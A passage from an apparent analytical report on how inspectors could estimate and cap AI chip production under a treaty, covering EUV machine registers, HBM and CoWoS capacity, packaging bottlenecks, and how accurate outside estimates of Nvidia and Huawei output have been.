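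Fabs can also increase output by using idle machines. In 2023, weak demand for phones and PCs pushed use of TSMC's 5 nm lines below 70%, according to Patel and colleagues. A line running at 70% of capacity can make 43% more wafers without new machines. Fabs have much less spare capacity today, but a treaty would have to work during the next downturn in the phone market, and restricting AI chips might itself leave machines idle.

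High-NA EUV machines, a newer type, complicate the calculation because one pass on them can replace several on a standard machine. Their wider numerical aperture lets them print finer detail. Intel already uses them for some layers of a processor in volume production, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). There are few of them, and some are for development. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* lists one at Intel, one at SK hynix and eight at other sites. Inspectors would still have to count machines that their owners call research tools, because a development line can print saleable wafers. Intel had exposed more than a million wafers on High-NA machines by October 2026, about two years before it plans to use the machines for its 14A process.

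The ceiling also applies only to chips that need EUV. Before EUV, fabs printed their finest layers with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength. A DUV machine can't print a very dense pattern in one exposure, but a fab can split the pattern across several masks and expose the same layer several times. This technique, called multi-patterning, takes more machine time and creates more chances for error. Web Directions' *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a summary of Patel's interview, describes it as China's current method for making advanced chips such as those at 7 nm.

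A fab without EUV machines would have an EUV ceiling of zero but could still make less advanced AI chips. Epoch's wafer estimate would also miss these chips because it covers only 5 nm and below. Inspectors would have to count immersion machines, the most capable DUV machines, which print through a thin layer of water, to set a ceiling for such a fab. That ceiling would be much looser, because ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026, twice its number of EUV machines, and they have many uses besides AI chips.

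### Machine deliveries as early warning

New EUV machines are easier to track than new wafers because one company, ASML, makes them all and sells only a few dozen a year. It shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025. ASML (2026) puts its capacity for 2026 at around 65 machines and plans to add 30% for 2027 and possibly another 30% for 2028. Tom's Hardware calculates that this would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. If ASML delivers all of these, the number of installed machines will roughly double in three years.

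Forecasts of these deliveries go out of date quickly. Earlier in 2026, Patel expected ASML to make about 80 machines in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. By July, ASML was considering going above that level in 2028, and in October it said even this would not meet demand. The order book would be more useful to inspectors, because customers have to commit early. ASML said in July that orders already covered nearly all of its 2027 output and that it had taken a significant number for 2028. Someone with access to those orders could see who was planning new capacity a year or more before the machines arrived.

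There doesn't seem to be a good public figure for how long a delivered machine takes to produce usable wafers. Patel gives two to three years for building a fab, but that includes constructing the building itself, and a company may put a new machine into an existing fab. ASML says its memory customers will bring their new capacity into use in phases over several years. Without published installation and start-up times, an inspector could treat the delivery date as the earliest possible start of extra production, but could not reliably predict when the wafers would appear.

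ASML also sells upgrades that make installed EUV machines faster. Tom's Hardware notes that these add capacity considerably sooner than new machines or new fabs, so they give less warning. An upgrade that raised a machine from 230 to 260 wafers an hour would let it process about 12,000 more 3 nm wafers a year if it ran 90% of the time. A register of machines would miss this added capacity unless it recorded upgrades as well as deliveries.

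A delivery is also weak evidence about AI chips in particular. A new machine at a logic fab that makes every kind of leading-edge chip may lead to more AI chips, more phone processors or both. The register is more useful for finding undeclared fabs. If its other equipment kept up, a hidden fab with ten EUV machines could process between 300,000 and 900,000 wafers a year at 3 nm, depending on which speed from the table is right. Even the lower figure is about three-quarters of the wafers that the four large designers used in 2025. An error of a few per cent in the register would therefore be far too large, and inspectors would have to know where every machine was.

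With several hundred machines, this looks achievable. The machines are also concentrated in few places. TechInsights listed 31 fabs using EUV and expected 28 more by the end of 2030, according to TechSpot's *EUV chip production will soon reach record levels of energy consumption*. ASML's continuing work on installed machines could help confirm their locations, since its service and upgrade business brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A fab's power use also makes it hard to hide. According to TechSpot, a current EUV machine uses up to 1,170 kilowatts, and these machines account for only about 11% of a fab's electricity. By that ratio, the hidden fab with ten machines would draw about 100 megawatts.

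## What do memory and packaging output reveal?

A count of HBM or CoWoS packaging covers mostly AI chips, unlike a count of logic wafers. Epoch AI estimates in its methodology that the four large designers accounted for about 90% of HBM by value and about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025.

These shares limit how many extra chips anyone could make unnoticed. If a secret programme obtained everything the four designers left over, it would have enough HBM to make about 11% as many chips as the four made, enough CoWoS capacity for about 15% as many, and enough logic for nine times as many. The HBM figure is probably below 11% in practice, because some of the leftover HBM already goes into AI chips from companies that Epoch does not track.

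Errors in the world total also matter less for HBM than for logic. A 1% error in total output equals only 1.1% of the AI share for HBM, compared with 10% for logic.

### Where HBM wafers leave the ordinary memory line

The early steps in making HBM are the same as for ordinary DRAM. According to Tech Times (2026), the manufacturer then etches deep holes through the silicon, lines them with insulating material and fills them with copper. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), carry power and data between the layers of the finished stack. The manufacturer next thins the wafer to between 50 and 100 microns, about the thickness of paper, and tests the dies. It then stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die, or up to sixteen for HBM4. HBM needs nearly 20 more steps than ordinary DRAM.

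*Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that a memory maker can convert an ordinary DRAM line to HBM mainly by adding tools for the TSVs and for bumps, the tiny metal contacts that join one die to the next. The industry therefore quotes HBM capacity as the number of wafers that can go through the TSV steps each month.

Inspectors should also count wafers at the TSV tools, because a count of wafers entering a memory fab has the same weakness as one at a logic fab. SK hynix processes about 550,000 DRAM wafers a month and uses roughly 30% of them, or 165,000, for HBM, according to Tech Times, citing a June 2026 report by the Korean trade publication The Elec. If the company quietly moved another 1% of its total wafers to HBM, the total would stay the same but the number of HBM wafers would rise by 3.3%. A count at the TSV tools would detect the change. That count would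 have to be corrected for the top die in each stack, which has no TSVs, so only seven of the memory dies in an eight-layer stack would have gone through those tools.

HBM also uses far more silicon per bit than ordinary memory. Micron's chief executive said that producing the same number of bits on the same process takes about three times as many wafers for HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as for DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers (Shilov, *Micron says high bandwidth memory is sold out for 2024*). This is partly because TSVs take up space. According to Patel and colleagues, SK hynix's HBM3 holds 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, against 0.296 for its DDR4, so a gigabyte of HBM3 covers 1.85 times the area.

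Lower yields probably explain much of the rest. If each bond between layers succeeds 99% of the time, a stack with eight bonds yields 92% and one with twelve yields 89%, though Patel and colleagues give 87% for the taller stack. They think the bigger losses come earlier, on the wafer, because the TSVs have to deliver enough power all the way up the stack.

The factor of three is also rising. Micron now puts it at more than three and says it increases with each generation, according to S&P Global (2026). Samsung expects the same trend. CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) reports its memory sales chief as saying HBM4E and HBM5 dies will be larger and have more metal layers. Anyone converting memory wafers into gigabytes would have to update the conversion for every generation.

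### How much HBM can the industry make?

The latest wafer figures come from trade reporters and their industry contacts, so they are approximate. *Samsung, SK hynix dramatically scaling up HBM production to meet rising demand* (Lee, 2026) reports an increase from 170,000 to 250,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026. The sentence with those figures doesn't name the company, but they match the 50% expansion that the article attributes to Samsung. Micron made 40,000 to 50,000 HBM wafers a month in 2025 and plans to add as many as 60,000 a month by the end of 2026, according to *美 마이크론, HBM 생산능력 2배 확대…삼성·SK 격차 줄인다* (권, 2026).

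| Company | HBM wafers a month | Planned for end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 165,000 (June 2026) | no figure |
| Samsung | 170,000 (around the start of 2026) | 250,000 |
| Micron | 40,000–50,000 (2025) | up to 100,000–110,000 |

These capacities are a poor guide to output. SK hynix's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about one and a half times Samsung's, although Samsung had at least as much HBM wafer capacity. SK hynix earned between 1.5 and 2.3 times as much per wafer of capacity, depending on how far Samsung's expansion had progressed. Samsung's yields may partly explain the gap, since Patel and colleagues described them in 2025 as worse than its rivals'.

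A forecast that Lee quotes from the brokerage KB Securities supports the same conclusion. KB expects Samsung to ship 11.2 billion gigabits of HBM in 2026, or 1.4 billion gigabytes. A wafer can hold about 1,400 GB at the density of SK hynix's HBM3, so a million wafers without defects would be enough. Samsung has capacity for two to three million wafers that year. The forecast shipments are therefore a third to a half of what those wafers could hold, and the difference would be larger with newer, denser dies. Failed dies, idle tools and unsold stock could all contribute to the gap. An estimate of gigabytes from wafer capacity alone could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

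Tech Times reports that SK hynix's new M15X fab will handle 40,000 DRAM wafers a month at first and about 80,000 in 2027, though Lee gives about 50,000 by the middle of that year. A much larger site at Yongin is due to add 360,000 a month by 2030, which would bring the company's total to around a million by 2030 or 2031. It is still unclear how many of those wafers will become HBM, but inspectors could find out early by watching orders for tools used only to make HBM.

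According to *AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다* (권, 2026), SK hynix was discussing orders in November 2026 for equipment to bond, cut and inspect HBM4. It wanted to install the equipment in the first half of 2027, probably at its P&T6 plant in Cheongju, which could produce over 20,000 more HBM wafers a month at full operation. The talks with suppliers were still under way, so the extra capacity isn't certain.

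Tracking bonding machines could give early warning for HBM, much as tracking EUV machines does for logic. Patel and colleagues write that the Korean firm Hanmi has a near-monopoly on the machines that press the layers of a stack together. When Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix in 2025, in a dispute over a rival's order, the fabs could have kept producing for perhaps weeks or months. Several competitors are now trying to take Hanmi's business, so a register of bonders would have to cover more suppliers than a register of EUV machines.

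It would also have to cover China. No Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), but Huawei ships HBM it designed itself, without disclosing who makes it. CXMT, the largest Chinese DRAM maker, is reportedly running early production of HBM3E. It has three fabs that can each process around 100,000 wafers a month, so it has plenty of ordinary DRAM to convert if it can master the later steps. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT's TSV capacity to match Micron's by the end of that year, which would have been tens of thousands of wafers a month. The later report suggests that having the tools is not enough to make good stacks.

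### Stacks, gigabytes, bandwidth or dollars?

HBM output measured in gigabytes can double without any increase in the number of AI chips. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory and its B300 has 288 GB. Before packaging losses, 288 million gigabytes are enough for 3.6 million H100s but only a million B300s. Someone who tracked gigabytes and assumed a constant amount per chip would have mistaken what was mostly growth in memory per chip for growth in the number of chips.

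The problem also arises within one generation. The H200 has 76% more memory than the H100, and the sales data combine the two. To estimate total memory, Epoch AI had to model how quickly the H200 replaced the H100, using clues such as delivery reports and remarks by Nvidia's chief executive.

Revenue has the same flaw as gigabytes, and it also changes with prices. TrendForce (2025) expected HBM4 to carry a price premium of more than 30%. If a supplier switched to HBM4 and shipped the same number of gigabytes, its revenue would rise by about that much. Shortages also push up prices.

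Bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, affects performance because AI models often spend more time waiting for data than computing. A stack of Micron's HBM3E delivers more than 1.2 terabytes per second, while a stack of its HBM4 delivers more than 2, an increase of over 60% according to Micron's *MU Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Switching from HBM3E to HBM4 would therefore raise total bandwidth even if the number of stacks stayed the same. Epoch calculates its bandwidth totals by multiplying estimated chip shipments by the bandwidth of each chip, so they can't provide an independent check on the number of chips.

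Stacks are the most useful unit because each one occupies a fixed place in a package, but converting them into a number of chips requires knowing the chip design. Huawei's Ascend 910B has four stacks and the B200 has eight, so 8,000 stacks could mean 2,000 Ascend 910Bs or 1,000 B200s. The amount of memory in a stack also varies. Micron's HBM3E comes in a 24 GB version with eight layers and a 36 GB version with twelve.

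| Unit | What can change | Possible error in the number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks | 4 per chip (Ascend 910B) or 8 (B200) | factor of 2 |
| Gigabytes | 80 per chip (H100) or 288 (B300) | factor of 3.6 |
| Bandwidth | over 1.2 TB/s per stack (HBM3E) or over 2 (HBM4) | factor of about 1.6, plus any change in stacks per chip |
| Dollars | premium of over 30% for HBM4 | factor of about 1.3, plus any change in gigabytes per chip |

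Stack height became important in 2026. On its October earnings call, SK hynix said that some customers were asking for shorter stacks so that they could build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory, according to 이 (2026), *SK하이닉스 "HBM 적층 단수 하향, 주문이 공급 2배 상회 영향*. A manufacturer with 9,600 memory dies can make 800 twelve-layer stacks or 1,200 eight-layer ones, enough for 100 or 150 chips at eight stacks per chip. SK hynix added that the dies in its eight-layer HBM4E hold more, which makes up for much of the capacity lost by using fewer layers.

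This would be a serious loophole in a treaty. If inspectors set a ceiling from memory wafers or dies and assumed twelve layers, a company could exceed it by half by ordering shorter stacks. Counting stacks would avoid this error. Inspectors could also count base dies, because every stack has exactly one, whatever its height. Samsung makes its base dies on its 4 nm logic lines, which it is considering expanding as HBM4 demand rises (Farooqui, 2026, *Samsung considers expanding 4nm capacity as HBM4 demand rises*). The records from those lines should match the number of stacks.

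### How many chips can TSMC package?

An HBM3E stack needs more than 1,000 wires to the processor beside it, according to Patel and colleagues, so anyone who diverted HBM would also need CoWoS or a similar packaging technology.

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so analysts rely on equipment suppliers and other industry sources. Epoch AI collected the year-end figures for 2023 to 2025. The last row of the table combines several later reports.

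| Time | CoWoS wafers a month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026, recent reports | 106,000–140,000 |

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives a figure at the low end of the 2026 range, "over 106,000". A China Times report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) gives more than 130,000, and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000 for the end of the year. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) has the highest estimate, 120,000 to 140,000. Epoch's range for the end of 2026, 90,000 to 110,000, now looks too low.

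Some of this disagreement may come from timing. If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 at the end of 2025 to 130,000 at the end of 2026, the average for the year would be 100,000. A figure of "106,000 in 2026" may mean something close to that average. But if the whole spread of 34,000 wafers a month is real, it would make about 490,000 B200s a month, at the 14.4 finished chips per packaging wafer worked out earlier.

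Forecasts have been further off. In 2025, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, predicted 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and thought shortages unlikely. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive still called capacity "extremely tight", according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). For 2027, the Tom's Hardware article gives a target of 227,000 wafers a month, and the China Times report gives 200,000.

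Packaging tools would give inspectors some warning, because suppliers need at least seven to nine months to deliver them (Chen 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). Testing equipment could provide a separate upper limit on output, since every finished chip has to pass through it. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

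To turn even an exact count of packaging wafers into a count of AI chips, an inspector would need to know the average number of chips per wafer. DIGITIMES expects the world to ship 26 million high-end AI accelerators for data centres in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. DIGITIMES also forecasts demand for 2.165 million of TSMC's CoWoS wafers that year. Together, these forecasts imply about 10.3 accelerators per wafer, well below the B200's 14.4. Packages are getting larger, and some of the wafers will hold server processors. An inspector who kept using the B200 figure would overestimate the number of AI chips by about 40%.

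### Packaging beyond TSMC

If TSMC packages 85.8% of the accelerators in that forecast, other companies will package about 3.7 million. TSMC already has ten advanced packaging facilities, according to TrendForce, so inspectors would have to cover those and a growing number of sites run by other companies.

The main outside packagers are ASE, based in Taiwan, and Amkor, based in the United States. Estimates of their capacity differ widely. The Economic Daily News, as relayed by TrendForce, expects outside packagers to add capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 CoWoS-type wafers a month in 2026. DIGITIMES expects ASE to reach 45,000 a month and Amkor 20,000 only at the end of 2027. It forecasts demand for 466,000 wafers from the two companies in 2027, 5.5 times as much as in 2026, which implies about 85,000 for all of 2026. Both sources expect much the same expansion, but DIGITIMES expects it about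 a year later, and public information doesn't settle which is right.

Many of these wafers will not become AI accelerators. DIGITIMES attributes the growth it forecasts at ASE and Amkor to two server CPUs, AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera. TSMC will also package some of these CPUs on its own lines. As CPUs adopt this kind of packaging, a count of packaging wafers will start to include chips that aren't AI accelerators, as a count of logic wafers already does. Inspectors could distinguish accelerators from CPUs by recording which packages receive HBM, since server CPUs normally use ordinary memory outside the package.

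Other packaging methods don't use CoWoS wafers. Intel's EMIB places small silicon bridges inside the package's substrate, which removes the need for a large interposer. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use EMIB for some Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027 and Google to adopt it for the TPU v9 in the first half of 2028. A count of CoWoS wafers would miss those chips, which come from two of the four largest designers.

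TSMC plans to change its own process too, by replacing round wafers with panels. TrendForce reports that it plans to begin pilot production of the new process, called CoPoS, in mid-2027, and mass production at Chiayi in Taiwan and in Arizona in 2028 or 2029. Panels hold a different number of packages than wafers, so inspectors would need a new way to convert output into packages. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, has also agreed to make interposers for TSMC and expects to increase production in the first half of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware.

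Finished packages containing HBM would be a better unit to count than packaging wafers, because the counts would be comparable across Intel, ASE and TSMC. Inspectors would still need access to every site. Memory suppliers could help them find those sites, since a company has to receive HBM before it can package AI chips.

### From scarce packaging to scarce memory

The bottleneck in AI chip production shifted from CoWoS packaging in early 2025 to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the end of the year. The table shows how much of each the four designers used, according to Epoch AI.

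| Quarter | Share of CoWoS capacity | Share of HBM by value |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

TSMC raised its CoWoS capacity from about 39,000 to 66,000 wafers a month during 2025, by Epoch's estimate, and the four designers used between 83% and 86% of it from the second quarter onwards. They also needed much more HBM. Nvidia's spending on it rose from about $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, partly because the B300 contains so much. American export controls cut Chinese purchases of HBM, which left more for the four designers.

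Every chip needs all the components, so the scarcest one sets the tightest ceiling on output. In the first quarter of 2025, unused CoWoS capacity was enough for only about 1% more chips, while unused HBM was enough for 18% more. In the fourth quarter, unused CoWoS capacity was enough for 19% more chips, but unused HBM was enough for only 3% more. An inspectorate that concentrated on packaging because it set the tightest ceiling in January would have had a much looser ceiling by December. It would have to calculate all the ceilings each quarter and use the lowest.

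The exact percentages are uncertain. Epoch says its estimates for CoWoS in the first quarter and HBM in the fourth, the quarters with the highest shares, are especially sensitive to its assumptions about timing and stocks. A 5% error in the HBM supply would exceed the apparent slack of 3%. The direction of the change is better supported, because SK hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for the year and industry reports described unused stocks of CoWoS-S in mid-2025. Supply of CoWoS-L, the version used for Blackwell, stayed tight throughout, so the 84% average probably overstates TSMC's spare capacity for packaging Blackwell chips.

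Since then, nearly every part of the supply chain has been short. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reported shortages of both advanced packaging and 3 nm to 2 nm wafers in April. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that all three were still in short supply in September. But HBM seems to be the scarcest. TrendForce expected the shortfall in CoWoS packaging to narrow from 20% to about 10% by the end of 2026, whereas SK hynix said in October that customers wanted more than twice the HBM it could supply. Customers often order more than they need during a shortage, so the real gap is probably smaller.

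TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026), a research note from the consultancy Cortex Advisory, agrees that the limit moved from packaging to HBM in the first half of 2026. It argues that the limit now depends on which suppliers' memory Nvidia has certified for its chips. If this is right, some HBM capacity can't immediately go into the chips that need it most, and a ceiling based on total HBM would be too high for Nvidia's newest products. Inspectors should still count the unused memory in the total, because it might suit another designer's chips.

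Scarcity also creates useful records, because memory makers allocate their output to customers in advance. Samsung has already allocated all of its 2027 HBM4, according to CNews, and Micron had allocated its 2026 HBM by the end of 2025, according to S&P Global. Inspectors with access to these allocations would know who was due to receive the memory before the factories made it, and could compare the plan with actual deliveries. But the shortage gives customers a reason to hoard, and a buyer could use stored stacks to exceed the ceiling in a later quarter.

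Memory capacity will probably set a looser limit on the number of AI chips as new fabs open. Samsung expects shortages to continue into 2028, and SK hynix thinks they could last until 2030. Once the shortages end, HBM makers may have idle capacity. If so, a limit calculated from capacity would leave room for many more undeclared chips, and inspectors would have to rely on counts of the stacks actually made.

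## How accurate have outside counts of chip production been?

Outside analysts rarely find out whether their counts of chip production were right. TSMC keeps its wafer numbers private, Nvidia only occasionally gives a total, and Huawei gives none. Analysts therefore check most of their estimates against other estimates, and only a few against figures from the chip companies themselves.

### Agreement between estimates

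Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2025 were close to SemiAnalysis's but higher in every quarter, by 13%, 6%, 11% and 4%. The difference probably has a steady cause, such as Epoch's use of a fixed wafer price, and would not cancel out over the year.

Agreement between two estimates is weaker evidence than a check against shipping records, because analysts can make the same mistakes. They read the same company accounts, and an analyst whose figure is far from a rival's has a reason to revise it. If they all assumed a wafer price 10% below the true one, their counts would still agree but would all be 11% too high.

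Epoch AI's estimate of AMD's share of CoWoS demand, 8.6%, is close to the 8% given by SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, but the two are not independent because Epoch takes most of its figures for total CoWoS capacity from SemiWiki. JP Morgan's estimates may be a better test. The bank puts Nvidia's use of CoWoS in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, against Epoch's 187,000, and AMD's in 2025 at 52,000, against 55,000. The gap is much larger for Google's TPUs, for which Epoch counts 51,000 wafers in 2024, while JP Morgan counts 70,000 for Broadcom, which arranges their production. Some of the extra wafers may be for Broadcom's other customers, but it's hard to tell because JP Morgan doesn't publish its method.

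Two estimates can also be close for the large users of a component and still differ on what is left over. TrendForce estimates that Nvidia used 68% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, and Epoch estimates 69%. With AMD, Google and Amazon added, TrendForce's total is 95% and Epoch's is 90%. A hidden programme's memory would have to come from the remainder, which is 5% of the market (roughly $1.8 billion) by TrendForce's estimate and 10% (roughly $3.5 billion) by Epoch's.

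### Checks against company figures

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive said that, excluding China, the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell packages. Epoch AI's sales model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period. The Hopper estimate is 8% too high and the Blackwell estimate is 15% too low. These errors mostly cancel, so the combined total is only 2% too low.

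The Hopper result is only a partly independent check, because Epoch took the chief executive's figures into account when it set its range of Hopper prices. His figures also included $100 billion of Hopper revenue, or $25,000 per chip. Epoch attributes about $126 billion to Hopper, which would mean 5 million chips at that price, but it also assumes a higher price, so its estimate is closer to 4 million. Some of the disagreement could be due to rounding, since both of Nvidia's Hopper figures are suspiciously round, but Epoch says rounding can't explain the Blackwell gap of 460,000 chips.

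Epoch's estimate for Amazon was much less accurate. Before Amazon disclosed its Trainium2 volumes, Epoch's figure was almost 80% too high. Analysts can estimate how many chips Nvidia sells by dividing its quarterly AI computing revenue by a price per chip, but Amazon builds Trainium mainly for its own data centres and reports no comparable sales figure.

Nvidia's H20 chip provides a check on a different part of the model, the estimated cost of production. Nvidia took a $1.9 billion write-down on H20s after American export restrictions in 2025. From that figure, Epoch AI calculates that the restrictions affected 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches separate reports. The calculation requires a production cost of about $2,700 to $3,200 per chip. An error of a third in Epoch's cost estimate would have produced an obvious mismatch, but an error of 5% or 10% could easily go unnoticed.

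Epoch treats the match as support for its cost estimates, which seems reasonable for the H20 and its close relatives. The match is weaker evidence for the Blackwell estimates, because Blackwell uses a newer kind of packaging with a much less certain yield. Write-downs can also be misleading, because they record what accountants think the stock is worth. AMD wrote down $800 million of its MI308X chips in 2025, then reversed $360 million of that when it received licences to sell some of them. A chip count based only on the remaining $440 million would have missed 45% of the batch.

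### The unexplained memory of late 2024

Epoch AI's FAQ puts the HBM residual for the fourth quarter of 2024 at about 38% of world supply, while its methodology gives 36%, or about $2.65 billion out of $7.5 billion. Epoch links the residual to Chinese companies stockpiling HBM before American export controls took full effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone sent China 7 million stacks in December. If these were mostly older 16 GB stacks at $12 to $15 per gigabyte, they were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, or at least half of the residual.

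An analyst who knew nothing about the export controls would probably have missed the stockpiling. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers used 64–68% of the world's HBM in each quarter of 2024, so the residual stayed at about a third of supply. In dollars, it rose from $1.6–1.8 billion in the third quarter to $2.65 billion in the fourth, but this large increase depends on an uncertain estimate of a fast-growing market. Epoch calculates the market's size from memory makers' remarks about their HBM revenue and Counterpoint's estimates of their market shares. If the fourth-quarter market had been $7 billion instead of $7.5 billion, the residual would have been only 31%.

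A harmless explanation was also possible, because CoWoS lines were almost full at the time and the extra HBM could have been waiting for packaging. Epoch lists unused capacity and suppliers' stocks as possible causes of a residual, along with designers it doesn't track and errors in the model. It also warns that quarterly residuals are less reliable than annual ones.

The residual's later fall is more convincing than its rise. In the first quarter of 2025, it dropped to 15%, or about $940 million. It would have stayed at 36% only if the market had been about $8.7 billion, a third larger than Epoch estimated. The annual residual also fell, from about 34% in 2024 to 10% in 2025, though partly because American designers bought much more memory.

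Even a clear signal in Epoch AI's components data would have come too late to stop the deliveries, because the data was released in May 2026, well after SemiAnalysis had published its estimate of Samsung's shipments. The residual therefore supported an explanation that analysts already had. Samsung's December shipments were enough for 875,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, assuming eight stacks per chip and before packaging losses.

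### How many chips does Huawei make?

Outside estimates of Huawei's AI chip production differ from one another far more than estimates of Nvidia's do. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, publishes no production figures. SMIC makes logic dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, but Huawei also obtained a large stock of dies from TSMC through a shell company, despite export controls.

The lowest estimate is the US government's. Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, gave it to Congress in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). That September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues argued in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that it was far too low. They built their estimate from Huawei's supplies of dies and HBM. Bloomberg reported Huawei's production plans the same month, citing people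 familiar with them, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports a count of 2025 shipments by the market-research firm IDC. DIGITIMES and Epoch AI have made forecasts for 2026, and World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增* carries a Wall Street Journal report on that year.

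| Estimate | Date | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, via Bloomberg Law | June 2025 | 200,000 at most | no figure |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese-made HBM alone |
| Bloomberg, via IEEE ComSoc | September 2025 | about 300,000 (910C only) | 600,000 (910C only) |
| IDC, via The Decoder | 2026 | 812,000 | no figure |
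| DIGITIMES | April 2026 | no figure | over 1.06 million |
| Wall Street Journal, via World Journal | July 2026 | about 750,000 | 1.5 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four, and those for 2026 by a factor of five or six. Analysts also disagreed about 2024. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a report of 200,000 Ascend 910Bs for that year, while Patel and colleagues later estimated total Ascend shipments at 507,000.

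Some of the spread comes from counting different things. The 910C has two logic dies, while the older 910B has one. Bloomberg's sources expected about a million Ascend dies in 2025, according to CryptoRank's *Huawei to double AI chip output in 2026, targeting 1.6 million dies*. If 600,000 of them went into 300,000 910Cs and the rest into 910Bs, Huawei would have made 700,000 chips, not far below the higher estimates. This conversion is rough because the sources' figures included dies already in stock and allowed for production failures, according to MEXC News' *Huawei's aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia's market dominance*.

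Estimates for the whole Chinese industry also depend on which chips are counted. DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, an increase of 136%, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese accelerator cards in 2025. DIGITIMES probably excludes many less powerful chips, so comparing its 2026 forecast with IDC's 2025 count would suggest growth of about 29% instead of 136%.

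Several of the 2025 estimates are close to 800,000, but they are not all independent. Epoch AI compiles its Huawei volumes from other analysts' estimates, so its figure can't confirm theirs. IDC's count of shipments is better evidence because IDC made it after the year had ended.

Revenue gives another rough check. Huawei's AI processors earned $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. If Huawei had sold only 200,000 chips, each would have brought in $37,500, about as much as a far more powerful Nvidia B200. If it had sold 800,000, the average would be about $9,400, which may be too low. At the $20,000 that Epoch assumes for one of Huawei's newer chips, the revenue would account for only 375,000 chips. The revenue therefore suggests that 200,000 is too low, but doesn't confirm 800,000.

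### Stored dies and SMIC's yield

Kessler may have been counting something different. He spoke of "production capacity", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, which might exclude chips made from stored TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million of those dies. The chip totals they give for 2024 and 2025 would have required about 2.0 to 2.2 million dies, before allowing for packaging losses. If at least about three-quarters of the packages worked, Huawei could have made all of those chips without any dies from SMIC.

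Even a perfect count of SMIC's wafers would therefore have been little help in estimating how many Ascends Huawei could ship in 2025. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies and Korean HBM in the 910C, which is some evidence that Huawei relied on its stocks.

SMIC's yield matters more as the stored dies run out, and it is hard to estimate from outside. In Epoch's example, if 70% of the 137 mm² dies for Huawei's Kirin phone processor work, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. By the same calculation, the yield for a 910C die, at about 665 mm², would be 18%. Raising the assumed yield for the phone die to 80% would nearly double the 910C estimate, to 34%.

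Estimates of SMIC's capacity vary by a similar factor. Patel and colleagues give 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025 and call this conservative. The Wall Street Journal puts China's advanced output in 2025 at about 30,000. Tom's Hardware describes a fivefold expansion to 100,000, which implies a starting point of 20,000. These figures may cover different companies, processes or parts of the year.

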